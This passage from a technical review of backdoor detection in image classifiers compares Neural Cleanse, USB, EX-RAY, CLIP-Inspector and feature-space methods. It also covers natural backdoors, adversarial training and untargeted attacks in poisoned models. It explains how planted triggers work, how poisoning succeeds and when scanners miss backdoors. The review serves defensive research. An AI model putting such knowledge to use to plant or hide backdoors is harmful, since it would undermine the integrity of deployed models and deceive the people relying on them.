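The two methods find similar distances for the backdoored GTSRB models, but for the clean ones Neural Cleanse's perturbation is more than four times as large as USB's. If both figures use the same norm, most of Neural Cleanse's distance for clean models, and most of its apparent gap between clean and backdoored models, comes from a search that stopped too early. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to USB's starting point, which they think helps it avoid poor solutions when there are many classes. A gap remains with either method, but a ratio of 13.6 is a poor estimate of how much the backdoor changed. Neural Cleanse and USB also each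 wrongly flagged 3 of the 15 clean GTSRB models as backdoored.

In Xu and colleagues' tests on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Neural Cleanse found average norms of 276.78 for a 20 by 20 trigger and 347.48 for a 25 by 25 trigger, and it flagged all 15 models in both cases. Since the index compares classes within one model, the target class must have stood out from the other nine. But the results include neither clean models nor the norms for the other classes, so we can't tell by how much.

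Tao and colleagues traced the weakness of Neural Cleanse to the way it multiplies the mask by the pattern. The effect of changing one depends on the current value of the other, so the optimizer can get stuck at a solution that no small step improves, even though a much better one exists. Their method drops the mask and searches directly for increases and decreases in each pixel, with a penalty that pushes small changes toward zero.

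In a normally trained CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse's pattern for turning planes into dogs changed 725 pixels and succeeded on 66 percent of the images, while the new method's changed 39 pixels and succeeded on 83 percent. For turning turtles into kangaroos in an ImageNet model, Neural Cleanse's pattern changed about 27,000 pixels and succeeded on 28 percent, while the new method's changed 822 and succeeded on 70 percent. Counting changed pixels exaggerates the difference, because Neural Cleanse minimizes the sum of the mask and leaves many very faint changes. But its patterns also succeeded less often, so the new method did find a smaller perturbation that reaches an uninfected class.

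A better search can therefore narrow the gap by finding smaller perturbations for the other classes, but it can also widen it. Tao and colleagues tested publicly available models with WaNet backdoors, in which the trigger is a slight warp, on four datasets. Neural Cleanse gave indices between 1.03 and 1.74, all below the threshold. The new search raised the indices to between 2.25 and 3.15 because it found much smaller patterns for the target class, which Neural Cleanse had missed.

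### Measurements on newer networks

Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds the gap, including in vision transformers, although it does not always show up in mask size. The gap also depends on the number of target classes. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) finds a clearly lower norm for the target class when there is only one, but similar norms across all classes when there are several targets.

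Jindal, Anand and colleagues (*CLIP-Inspector*, 2026) studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. They adapted a vision-transformer version to ten datasets by training only a small added network that adjusts the descriptions for each image. For each dataset, they trained one clean model and four with different backdoors.

For one such set of five models, they list the masks that Neural Cleanse found. In the clean model, the class that the backdoored models had as their target needed a mask of 9,875, about a fifth of the image. In the backdoored models, it needed a mask of between 575 and 4,896, smaller by a factor of 2 to 17.

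Yet Neural Cleanse failed as a detector here. Across all ten datasets, it identified 4 of the 40 target classes and flagged 140 uninfected ones. Ranking the models by their anomaly scores separated clean from backdoored ones no better than chance. Jindal and colleagues attribute this to the method's preference for small patches, which suits neither faint patterns covering the whole image nor warps. The spread between classes may also contribute, as in the third row of the invented example. In the five models just described, the largest mask for another class was between about 17,000 and 20,000, so even in the clean model one class needed little more than half as much as another.

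Their own method turns the measurement around. Instead of fixing the success rate and minimizing the size, it fixes the size and compares success rates. For each class, it searches for one pattern that changes no pixel by more than 4/255, or about 0.016, and sends 1,000 unrelated photographs to that class. It then tests the pattern on other photographs. These are the results for Caltech101, a collection of object photographs:

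| Backdoor | Success for the target class | Highest success for another class |
|---|---|---|
| none (same class, clean model) | 7.5% | 33.9% |
| BadCLIP (faint pattern over the whole image) | 94.7% | 28.5% |
| blended picture | 99.0% | 26.3% |
| SIBA (faint changes to about 3% of pixels) | 92.7% | 26.9% |
| WaNet (warp) | 73.3% | 22.7% |

The clean model is a good control because the target class was not especially easy to reach before poisoning, and the success rates for the other classes hardly differ between the clean and backdoored models. The blended picture provides the strongest evidence. This trigger changes some pixels by at least 40/255, yet a pattern limited to a tenth of that in the L-infinity norm sent almost every image to the target class. The method correctly classified 47 of the 50 models as clean or backdoored.

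All these searches can still miss the best pattern. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, avoid the problem by measuring distance in the features just before the final layer. They look for the shortest vector s that, when added to the features of every image in a small clean set, makes class k win:

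minimize ½|s|² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (s + h_i) ≥ 0, for every image i and every class j ≠ k

Here h_i is the features of image i, and w_k and w_j are the final layer's weights for the two classes. Because the final layer is linear, each condition is linear in s, and the problem has no false minima where a search could get stuck. For each rival class j, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so a ten-class model has nine conditions, however many images there are.

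Iwahana and colleagues treat a class as the target if its vector is unusually short, then retrain the model to resist that vector. This suppressed several types of backdoor in several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. The repair depends on picking the right class, so its success is indirect evidence that the gap is not just a result of poor searches. However, the vector's length is a distance in feature space, and there may be no change to the pixels that shifts the features in exactly this way. One unusual image can also determine the length, because the vector must move all images into the class.

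The largest comparison comes from *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, in which Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) feed random feature vectors, rather than images, into the last part of a network and record how strongly the model responds with each class. They assume that a backdoor enlarges or distorts the region of feature space that the model assigns to the target class, so random vectors should land there unusually often or produce unusually high scores for that class.

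They tested more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models with 14 architectures, including vision transformers, and 21 types of attack. The method detected 99.03 percent of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11 percent of the clean ones. It took about 13 milliseconds per model, whereas Yu and colleagues say Neural Cleanse takes more than eight days for a model with 250 classes. The result shows that the target class is unusual in many more networks than the searches have covered, but the method measures the size of the class's region in feature space, not its distance from real images. A class can occupy a large region and still be far from the features of most photographs.

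## Can a class be this close without a backdoor?

A class can stand out from the others in a network that nobody has tampered with. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched for untargeted universal perturbations in six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each perturbation could change a pixel value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. On photographs not used in the search, the perturbations changed 77.8 to 93.7 percent of the predictions.

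The search didn't aim at any class, so the new predictions could have been spread over all 1,000. For one of the networks, GoogLeNet, they drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in a cluster pointed to the same label. They call these labels "dominant" and hypothesize that they occupy large regions of the space of images, but a label's region could also lie close to many images without being large. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) repeats the experiment on VOC2012, another photograph collection, and again finds a few labels that attract many images. Similar classes, such as cat and dog, also tended to replace each other.

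A dominant label need not have a small universal distance, because several of them divide the images among themselves.

The perturbations also worked on networks they weren't made for. One made for VGG-19 changed more than 53 percent of the predictions in each of the other five networks, so part of the weakness must come from something the networks share, such as their training images.

### Patches that force a chosen class

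Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, aimed at one class and limited the area of the change instead of its strength. They pasted a patch p into a photograph x at a random location l, with a random rotation and scale t, and adjusted the patch to maximize

E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here A is the pasting operation, ŷ the chosen class and E the average over photographs, locations and transformations. They printed a patch made for the class "toaster" and laid it on a table beside a banana. The network VGG16 classified the scene as a banana with 97 percent confidence without the patch and as a toaster with 99 percent confidence with it.

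The printed patch makes networks without a backdoor predict a chosen class, as a patch trigger does in backdoored networks. Brown and colleagues point out that the printed patch has to be much larger than an attack on a single image, where changing one pixel can be enough to produce some wrong class.

"Adversarial Patch" suggests that the patch exploits the way image classification is set up. A photograph may show several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to respond to the most salient object. An optimized patch can be more salient than any real object. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, was much less effective at making the network classify the image as a toaster.

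In the earlier two-feature example, the clean model gave feature v no weight because v measured only the trigger. Suppose v instead measures something typical of toasters, and the clean model has learned a weight of 2 for it. A real toaster with v = 2 adds 4 points, too few to make up a deficit of 10. A patch that an optimizer has pushed to v = 6 adds 12 points, enough to change the prediction to toaster. The network needs weights like this to recognize any class, so an attacker can exploit them without planting a backdoor.

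### Natural backdoors

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) study how small such patterns can be in ordinary models. They define a natural backdoor as a fixed transformation that makes a normally trained model misclassify most inputs, although a person would still assign them to their original classes. They downloaded 56 models: 20 for ImageNet, 20 for CIFAR-10, 14 for text and 2 for analyzing software. They then searched the models for the kinds of trigger used in known backdoor attacks, counting a trigger only if it was no larger than the attacker's.

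A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, 0.9 percent of the image, made a clean VGG16 assign 93.82 percent of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class. The backdoor trigger planted in the comparison model was larger, covering 4.6 percent of the image.

For the CIFAR-10 models, they tried five or six random target classes and reported the highest success rate for each model. These are the averages over the 20 models for some of the attacks:

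| Kind of trigger | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of an image from another class | 99.95% |
| Small patch | 88.31% |
| Blended pattern | 86.39% |
| Input-dependent trigger | 57.73% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 31.50% |

The first row is unsurprising, because replacing half the picture often changes what it shows. The low rate in the last row indicates that warps have hardly any natural counterpart. The figures are maximums, so they show that a typical clean model has at least one class within reach of a trigger of the size attackers use, not that all its classes are. A rate of 88 percent is also below the 99 percent that Wang and colleagues require, and reaching it could take a larger patch.

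Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors across all the models, compared with 24 for Neural Cleanse and 53 and 65 for two other trigger searches, ABS and DualTanh. The total depends on how many kinds of transformation one tries. When they searched the frequency spectrum of images, which their collection of attacks did not cover, they also found triggers, with an average success rate of 89.40 percent in 20 models.

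These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, whose three searches flagged none of 50 clean CIFAR-10 networks. The anomaly index compares classes within one model, so ten classes that are all fairly close produce no outlier. A natural backdoor only has to be small in absolute terms, so a network can have one without being flagged.

Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, then tried them on networks with other architectures. Most succeeded on more than 70 percent of the images, compared with 10 percent by chance, although one type worked on only about half the images in three of the networks. They suspect that the networks all learn the same superficial features from the shared dataset. Triggers built on a single family of architectures worked less well on other families, so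 the architecture matters too.

Natural triggers also work less reliably than planted ones when other images are superimposed on them. STRIP, a defense, superimposes clean images on a suspicious input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, on the assumption that a planted trigger will keep producing the target class. With natural patch triggers, STRIP missed at least 20 percent of the triggered images in 17 of 20 ImageNet models. Tao and colleagues explain that these triggers consist of ordinary features, which the features of the superimposed images obscure.

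### Telling a planted trigger from a natural one

False alarms are a practical problem when scanning models for backdoors. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) studied them using models from TrojAI, a competition run by the US research agency IARPA. Participants must pick out the backdoored models from a large collection. The second round had 552 clean and 552 backdoored models, which classify artificial traffic signs against street backgrounds.

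Some of the signs are nearly identical. In one clean model, two classes are blue octagons that differ only in a small symbol at the center. ABS found a small trigger that makes the model classify the first sign as the second, and the trigger resembles the second sign's symbol. The same happens with real photographs: a 25-by-25-pixel patch that resembles the eye and beak of a junco, a small bird, made a clean ImageNet model classify 78 percent of hummingbirds as juncos.

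Both examples only require reaching one class from one other, which is a weaker requirement than reaching it from all the others. A trigger search can't avoid such cases by accepting only tiny patterns, because attackers use large ones too. The planted polygons in the second round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues ran ABS with a limit of 3,200 pixels on pattern size, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

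Their method, EX-RAY, compares the features a trigger uses with the features that normally separate the two classes. Let V be the original class, T the class that the trigger produces, g(x) the features of image x in a late layer, and h the rest of the network. The method looks for the smallest mask M, with values between 0 and 1, for which

h(M · g(x_T) + (1 − M) · g(x_V)) = T

h(M · g(x_V) + (1 − M) · g(x_T)) = V

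In other words, exchanging the features selected by M turns each image into the other class. The first condition alone would miss triggers that work by suppressing V's features instead of adding T's. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the mask M₁ that separates clean images of V from clean images of T.
2. Find the mask M₂ that separates clean images of V from the same images with the trigger.
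3. Treat the trigger as natural if the overlap of the masks, the sum of min(M₁, M₂), exceeds a set share of the smaller mask.

If the masks overlap too little, a further check tests whether each works in place of the other. A model counts as clean if all the triggers found in it are natural.

The table shows how many models each search flagged before and after Liu and colleagues added EX-RAY. The TrojAI rows cover polygon triggers.

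| Search | Models | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | TrojAI, round 2 | 180, then 127 of 252 | 332, then 73 of 552 |
| ABS | TrojAI, round 2 | 254, then 198 of 276 | 218, then 19 of 552 |
| ABS | TrojAI, round 4 | 137, then 105 of 143 | 355, then 53 of 504 |
| ABS | ImageNet | 7, then 7 of 7 | 7, then 0 of 17 |

The false alarms fell sharply, but in every TrojAI row the method also labeled some backdoored models as clean. The fourth round had another source of false alarms. Participants received only 2 to 5 clean images, compared with 10 to 20 before, and a search can easily find a meaningless pattern that works on so few.

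EX-RAY sometimes fails to distinguish a planted trigger from a natural difference between classes. In one clean model, two signs were so alike that an arbitrary small change was enough to confuse them. The trigger resembled neither sign's features, so the method classified it as planted. In a backdoored model, the attacker's trigger was a red polygon, and the two classes already differed in whether their border was red or white. Because the trigger used the same feature as this normal difference, EX-RAY classified the model as clean.

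### The 23 extra classes in YouTube Face

Neural Cleanse's 23 false alarms in the YouTube Face model are harder to interpret because that model did have a backdoor. Wang and colleagues don't regard them as a problem. They say that the 23 classes really are more vulnerable than the rest, which is useful for the model's user to know, and that their repair method fixes all vulnerable classes.

The reply is a reasonable description of the distances, but it doesn't explain them. The faces are unlikely to be the whole reason, since the search flagged nobody in the clean model. Poisoning may have brought other classes closer along with the target, or the two training runs may have produced different weak classes, and one pair of models isn't enough to tell which. The number of uninfected people flagged also depends on the procedure. The faster version of the search, which finished only some of the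 classes, flagged 9 instead of 23, while the target's index hardly changed (3.92 instead of 3.91).

### Adversarial training changes the baseline

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist perturbations by training it on perturbed images with their correct labels. This should move the classes further apart, which is why TrojAI's organizers introduced it in the third round. Liu and colleagues found fewer false alarms in that round than in the second, but they still found many when they allowed large triggers.

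Tao and colleagues tested five adversarially trained ImageNet models. In those trained against weak perturbations, they still found natural patches within their size limit that worked on more than 70 percent of images. The patch had to exceed that size limit only in the model trained against the strongest perturbations, with an L2 limit of 5. That model's accuracy was 56.13 percent, compared with 75.80 percent for a normal one. Adversarial training can therefore increase the distance to a class, but here a clear increase came with a large loss of accuracy.

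Adversarial training can also make a backdoor easier to plant. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) found that networks become more vulnerable to backdoor attacks as they become more robust to adversarial examples. The paper's NeurIPS reviewers were less sure about the cause. According to the meta-review, robust networks use different features from ordinary ones and so respond more readily to triggers that appear only on correctly labeled images of the target class. This would make sense, because adversarial training makes faint features unreliable, which leaves a conspicuous patch as one of the best remaining clues to the class.

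*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that the trade-off depends on the perturbations used in training. The researchers added a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard to correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images of the target class. With L-infinity training, the attack became more successful as the perturbation limit rose to 12/255, where it worked on all images. At 16/255 it almost stopped working, but accuracy on clean images had dropped to about 70 percent. Training against small shifts in pixel positions cut the success rate to about 3 percent while keeping accuracy at 84 percent.

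The pattern was reversed when the trigger was a blended cartoon picture. L-infinity training with a limit of 4/255 reduced attack success from 98.47 to 4.56 percent, while training against pixel shifts worked poorly. These results are consistent with the sizes of the triggers, since a blended picture is small in the L-infinity norm and a checkerboard patch is not. Gao and colleagues think that training against pixel shifts helps against patches because shifting pixels distorts the patches.

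*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) found that adversarial training protected against backdoors instead of increasing vulnerability to them. Ordinary training produced a backdoor that always worked, even with 5 percent of the training data poisoned. Under PGD adversarial training, the success rate stayed between 0 and 5 percent, including at higher levels of poisoning. With 5 percent poisoned, the adversarially trained network misclassified 7 percent of its training images, compared with 2 percent when none were poisoned. The increase matches the share of poisoned images, which suggests that the network never learned the false labels.

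The effect of adversarial training on the distance gap depends on whether the backdoor survives. If training moves the ordinary classes farther away but leaves a patch backdoor in place, the target class could stand out more than before. Training that prevents the backdoor leaves no planted shortcut to find.

### From a small distance to a planted backdoor

A small universal distance shows that a class is vulnerable, because anyone who finds the perturbation can use it, whether or not someone planted the weakness. The distance suggests a backdoor more strongly if clean models for the same task rarely have classes with distances that small.

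In TrojAI's second round, Neural Cleanse flagged 71 percent of the backdoored models and 60 percent of the clean ones. At these rates, if one model in 100 had a backdoor, a flagged model would have a 1.2 percent chance of being backdoored, barely above the 1 percent chance before the scan. With EX-RAY, the chance would be 3.7 percent. A flag would be strong evidence of a backdoor on the CIFAR-10 networks of Xu and colleagues, where Neural Cleanse caught most backdoors and raised no false alarms.

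## Do ordinary adversarial attacks end up in the target class?

If the target class attracts perturbations in general, untargeted attacks on single images should end up there more often than in other classes. Three groups of researchers have counted where these attacks end up in backdoored models. For WaNet backdoors on CIFAR-10, the share that ends up in the target class ranges from 1 percent to more than 40 percent.

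### The conflicting counts

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, ran adversarial attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images against networks with a WaNet backdoor, whose trigger slightly warps the image. They made each of the ten classes the backdoor's target in turn, and each time the network classified more than 40 percent of the adversarial examples as the target class. In a clean network, the examples spread evenly across the classes, or about 10 percent per class.

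Changing the target class helps check whether the backdoor causes the pattern. Adversarial examples may often end up in a particular class on clean models too, but that class would then stay common wherever the attacker placed the target. Mu and colleagues found that the most common wrong class moved with the target. This also happened in all-to-all attacks, where each class has a different target, so one generally common class can't explain the pattern. They report the same alignment for other triggers and for GTSRB traffic signs, and Niu and colleagues report it for ImageNet. The 40 percent figure applies only to CIFAR-10.

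Abad and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset. They ran untargeted PGD on ResNet-18 networks with four types of backdoor, all targeting class 0. The attacks caused many misclassifications, but class 0 was among the least common results. With the WaNet backdoor, 1.03 percent of the examples ended up in class 0.

This is well below the 10 percent that class 0 would receive if the examples were spread evenly. Backdoor training may have moved class 0 farther from typical images, or class 0 may already have been hard to reach in networks trained this way. Abad and colleagues report class counts only for backdoored networks and never change the target, so their results fit both explanations.

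Karayalçin and colleagues ran untargeted PGD on 3,200 images for each of their publicly available vision transformers, again with class 0 as the backdoor target. The backdoor attacks on these models include BPP, which reduces the number of color levels in an image, SSBA, which adds a faint pattern made separately for each image, and TrojanNN, which uses a patch designed to activate particular neurons. The table shows how many adversarial examples were classified as the target class when the attacker had poisoned 10 percent of the training images.

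| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 19.6% | 7.6% | not tested |
| TrojanNN (patch) | 17.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| Blended picture | 19.5% | 0.2% | not tested |
| Input-aware | not tested | 0.0% | not tested |
| SSBA | 15.9% | 0.1% | 69.5% |
| WaNet (warp) | 37.6% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| BPP | 20.5% | 41.5% | not tested |
| Even spread over all classes | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

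The WaNet result on CIFAR-10 is close to that of Mu and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, few adversarial examples ended up in the target class for most backdoors, and even for BadNets and WaNet, Karayalçin and colleagues found that some other classes received similar shares.

An even spread is probably the wrong baseline for these models, because class 0 may receive 15 to 20 percent of the examples in any vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Its share lies between 14 and 21 percent for BadNets, TrojanNN, the blended picture and SSBA, whether the attacker poisoned 1, 5 or 10 percent of the images. Triggers this different would be unlikely to have such similar effects. If class 0 does have this higher baseline, only WaNet and BPP show a clear effect on CIFAR-10, and not at every poisoning rate. Counts from a clean vision transformer would settle this, but the published counts don't include one.

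### Which differences could explain the conflict?

The experiments differ in several ways at once. The table compares their settings for CIFAR-10.

| | Mu and colleagues | Abad and colleagues | Karayalçin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | PreAct ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16, a vision transformer |
| Starting weights | not stated | pretrained on ImageNet | not stated; downloaded as finished backdoored models |
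| Poisoned training images | 10% | 5% or 10% | 1%, 5% or 10% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 94 to 95% | 79% | 95% on average in the models with strong backdoors |
| Success of the backdoor | 99 to 100% | 60% (WaNet) to 97% (BadNets) | above 90% in 12 of 18 models |
| Norm and limit of the attack | chosen for each backdoor; no values in the main text | L-infinity, 8/255 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
| Steps of the attack | no value in the main text | 20 | 5 |
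| WaNet examples in the target class | more than 40% | 1.03% | 11.4 to 37.6% |

The number of classes can't fully explain when the effect occurs. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that it is largely confined to datasets with few classes, and more classes do give an attack more nearby alternatives. But Abad and colleagues found no attraction with only ten classes, and 69.5 percent of adversarial examples landed in the target class for the SSBA model on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

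In the corresponding SSBA model with 5 percent poisoning, only 3.8 percent of adversarial examples ended in the target class, although the two backdoors were almost equally reliable (98.9 and 99.3 percent). The success rate of a backdoor therefore doesn't determine how many untargeted attacks end in its target class. A blended-picture backdoor on CIFAR-100 also worked on 99.5 percent of triggered images but attracted 0.2 percent of the adversarial examples.

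A weak backdoor could still partly explain the 1.03 percent. The WaNet trigger of Abad and colleagues worked on only 60.29 percent of images, compared with 99.50 percent for Mu and colleagues. But the BadNets trigger of Abad and colleagues worked on 97.30 percent, and untargeted attacks on that network didn't favor the target class either.

The poisoning rates overlap, so they are unlikely to explain the conflicting results from the two groups that used ResNets. In the vision transformers, more poisoning had no consistent effect. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, the target's share rose from 11.4 percent at 1 percent poisoning to 37.6 percent at 10 percent. For BPP, the share rose from 32.2 to 59.3 percent at 5 percent poisoning and then fell to 20.5 percent.

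Architecture seems an unlikely explanation too. The two ResNets differ mainly in the order of operations inside each block. The vision transformers work quite differently, yet their results were closer to those of Mu and colleagues. But nobody has trained both ResNets on the same poisoned data and attacked them with the same settings.

The training procedure is a better candidate. Abad and colleagues started from networks trained on ImageNet and adapted them to CIFAR-10 for at most 20 passes through the data. These networks misclassified about a fifth of the clean test images, compared with about a twentieth for Mu and colleagues. In a less accurate network, more images are likely to lie close to some wrong class, and an untargeted attack can stop there. This would lower the share of attacked images that end up in the target class, but no experiment has varied only the training procedure.

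The attack settings are the other main candidate explanation. Mu and colleagues say they "adaptively" chose the perturbation settings for each type of backdoor. They may have needed to do this to make the attacks succeed or to make the pattern clearer. Either way, the settings matter because an untargeted attack on the same network can end up in different classes at different perturbation limits.

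### Why the nearest class usually wins

Abad and colleagues attribute their result to untargeted PGD crossing the nearest boundary, which for most inputs isn't the boundary of the target class. This explanation is compatible with a small universal distance to the target, as the earlier example of a handwritten 7 showed.

Let d_k(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that moves image x to class k. An ideal untargeted attack ends in whichever class has the smallest d_k(x). A universal perturbation to class k has to move every image, including the most difficult one, so

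δ(k) ≥ max d_k(x), over all images x that it must move

The invented distances below apply this to four kinds of image. The target class is frog.

| Image | To cat | To dog | To truck | To car | To frog (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | – | 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Dog | 0.3 | – | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Truck | 2.1 | 2.4 | – | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Car | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | – | 1.1 |
| Largest distance | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

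Suppose a single change of size 1.3 sends all four images to frog. The universal distance to frog is then at most 1.3, while the universal distance to any other class is at least 2.3. Yet an ideal untargeted attack never reaches frog, because frog is only the second-closest class for every image. Cats and dogs are closer to each other than to frog, as are trucks and cars.

Finding no preferred class with untargeted attacks therefore doesn't show that a model has no backdoor, and Abad and colleagues draw the same conclusion. The test can reveal some backdoors, as the WaNet results of Mu and colleagues indicate, but it will miss a target class that is moderately close to every input without being the closest class to any of them.

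### How the limit can change the winner

Crossing the nearest boundary is only an approximation of what untargeted PGD does. PGD keeps increasing the loss until it has used all its steps, even after the input reaches a wrong class, so the input can end up in a class that was farther away at first if that class's score rises faster.

In the earlier linear example, the target class starts 10 points behind the true class and gains 8.25 points for each unit of perturbation in the best direction. We can add a class similar to the true one, such as dog for an image of a cat, that starts only 1 point behind but gains only 2 points per unit. We assume that the two directions are perpendicular, so moving in one does not help the other class. The table shows each class's lead over the true class if the perturbation goes entirely in its direction.

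| Size of the perturbation | Lead of the similar class | Lead of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −5.9 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.8 |
| 1.44 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.5 |

The similar class has the nearest boundary, at 0.5. With a limit of 1, the attack can reach only the similar class. With a limit of 2, it can increase the loss more by moving the input into the target class. The same backdoor would therefore seem to attract untargeted attacks in an experiment with the larger limit but not in one with the smaller limit.

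Whether PGD finds the better solution also depends on its path. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. Its gradient with respect to a wrong class's score equals the probability the model gives that class. The similar class's score starts 9 points above the target's, so its probability is e⁹, or about 8,100, times as high. The target's score rises about four times as fast, but the initial pull toward the similar class is still roughly 2,000 times as strong.

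Where the similar class and the target class need opposite changes to a pixel, PGD will first make the change that favors the similar class. This raises that class's probability and strengthens the pull toward it. PGD may switch to the target class later or never, depending on the number and size of its steps and its random starting point. The attack is more likely to end in the target class if the backdoor's shortcut is very steep, because the target's score can then overtake the others within a few steps.

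This hypothesis could reconcile the high and low counts. Abad et al. and Karayalçin et al. both ran their untargeted attacks only at a perturbation limit of 8/255. A direct test would be to repeat the attack with a range of limits and step counts on one backdoored network and on a clean network trained in the same way.

### A patch that the attack cannot draw

The norm can also keep an attack from reproducing the trigger. Abad and colleagues use a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels as their BadNets trigger. On a mid-gray background, this patch raises 27 values (nine pixels with three color channels each) by 0.5, but the L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows each of the image's 3,072 values to change by only about 0.031.

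| Change to a 32 by 32 color image | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patch on mid-gray: 27 values by 0.5 | 13.5 | 2.60 | 0.5 |
| Largest change allowed at 8/255: 3,072 values by 0.031 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

The patch has an L2 length of 0.5 × √27, or about 2.6. A perturbation that changes every value by the maximum of 0.031 has a length of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.7, which is only two thirds of the patch's length. Within the patch area, the attack can make only about 6 percent of the trigger's change. Raising the limit to 32/255 allows an L2 length of about 7, far more than the patch's, but the attack still can't reproduce the patch because no value can change by more than 0.125.

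An L-infinity attack could use such a backdoor only by producing a similar effect inside the network with many faint changes across the image. A warp often changes pixel values only slightly, so L-infinity attacks can probably exploit a warp backdoor more easily than a patch backdoor.

Karayalçin and colleagues' results only partly support this. The effects were strongest for WaNet, BPP and SSBA, whose triggers are all hard to see. On CIFAR-100, however, 7.6 percent of the adversarial examples ended up in the target class with the BadNets patch and only 0.2 percent with the blended picture, even though a faint copy of the picture fits within the limit much better than a faint copy of the patch.

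The norm cannot explain the low counts of Abad and colleagues either, because the target class was within reach for nearly every image. When they ran PGD *toward* that class with the same limit and number of steps, it reached the class for 98.18 percent of images with the BadNets backdoor and 99.07 percent with WaNet. The untargeted attack ended in another class because that class was easier to reach or because the gradient at the start pointed more strongly toward it.

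### Do the perturbations use the backdoor?

An adversarial example can land in the target class without using the backdoor, because the network also has ordinary features for recognizing that class. To tell whether a perturbation used the backdoor, Karayalçin and colleagues compared its effect inside the vision transformer with the backdoor direction, which is the average shift that the trigger causes. For each layer, they subtracted the clean image's class token from the perturbed image's class token and computed the cosine similarity between this difference and the backdoor direction. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular, and −1 means opposite.

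The table gives the average similarities for some models with 10 percent poisoning, first for examples that landed in the target class and then for those that didn't.

| Model | Layer 7: target, other | Layer 11: target, other |
|---|---|---|
| BPP, CIFAR-100 | 0.84, 0.21 | 0.87, 0.12 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.72, −0.18 | 0.73, −0.06 |
| SSBA, Tiny ImageNet | 0.80, 0.27 | 0.87, 0.22 |
| BadNets, CIFAR-100 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.29, −0.02 |
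| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | −0.02, −0.03 | 0.35, −0.10 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.21, −0.17 | 0.23, −0.08 |

The middle layers are more informative than the last ones, because near the output all examples that the network assigns to the target class should look somewhat alike, whatever caused the prediction. Karayalçin and colleagues explain the modest late-layer similarity for BadNets this way. For BPP and WaNet on CIFAR-100, the similarity is already high in layer 7, so the perturbations that reached the target class produced much the same internal signal as the trigger. For BadNets, the perturbations that reached the target class are no more similar to the trigger in that layer than those that didn't.

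Similarity can be high even when few examples reach the target class. For WaNet on CIFAR-100, only 4 percent of the examples reached it, but those that did mostly followed the backdoor direction. On CIFAR-10, more than a third reached the target, but the average similarity was only about 0.2. The similarities varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.49 in layer 7, so some perturbations probably followed the direction and many others did not. The CIFAR-10 model comes closest to the result of Mu and colleagues, but its count alone would greatly overstate how often the attack used the backdoor.

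Mu and colleagues also measured the distance between the final features of adversarial and triggered images for three backdoors besides WaNet. When they made the adversarial images on the backdoored network instead of a clean one, this distance fell from 124.22 to 75.09 for a blended picture, from 135.91 to 78.18 for a pattern of faint stripes, and from 40.42 to 28.66 for an input-aware trigger. These reductions of 29 to 42 percent are smaller than the 67 percent for WaNet, and they too could partly reflect that the two kinds of image share a predicted class.

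PGD can move against the BadNets direction when it starts from images that contain the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues attacked such images to move them out of the target class, using 15 steps instead of 5 because earlier work had found that triggered images take longer to change. In the CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, the attack returned 67.8 percent of the images to their original class. Its effect in layer 11 had an average similarity of −0.92 to the backdoor direction, so it almost exactly reversed the trigger's internal effect without erasing the patch from the image.

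The images that ended in some other class had an average similarity of −0.89, so moving against the backdoor direction takes an image out of the target class but doesn't determine which class it ends up in. When PGD starts from a triggered image, it has to reduce the target class's score, and moving against the backdoor direction is an obvious way to do this. When the untargeted attack starts from a clean image, it only has to reduce the true class's score relative to any other class's, which it can do without the backdoor.

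### Attacks aimed at the target class

A targeted attack removes the competition from other classes. Abad and colleagues report the following success rates for PGD toward the backdoor's target in ResNet-18, with a limit of 8/255:

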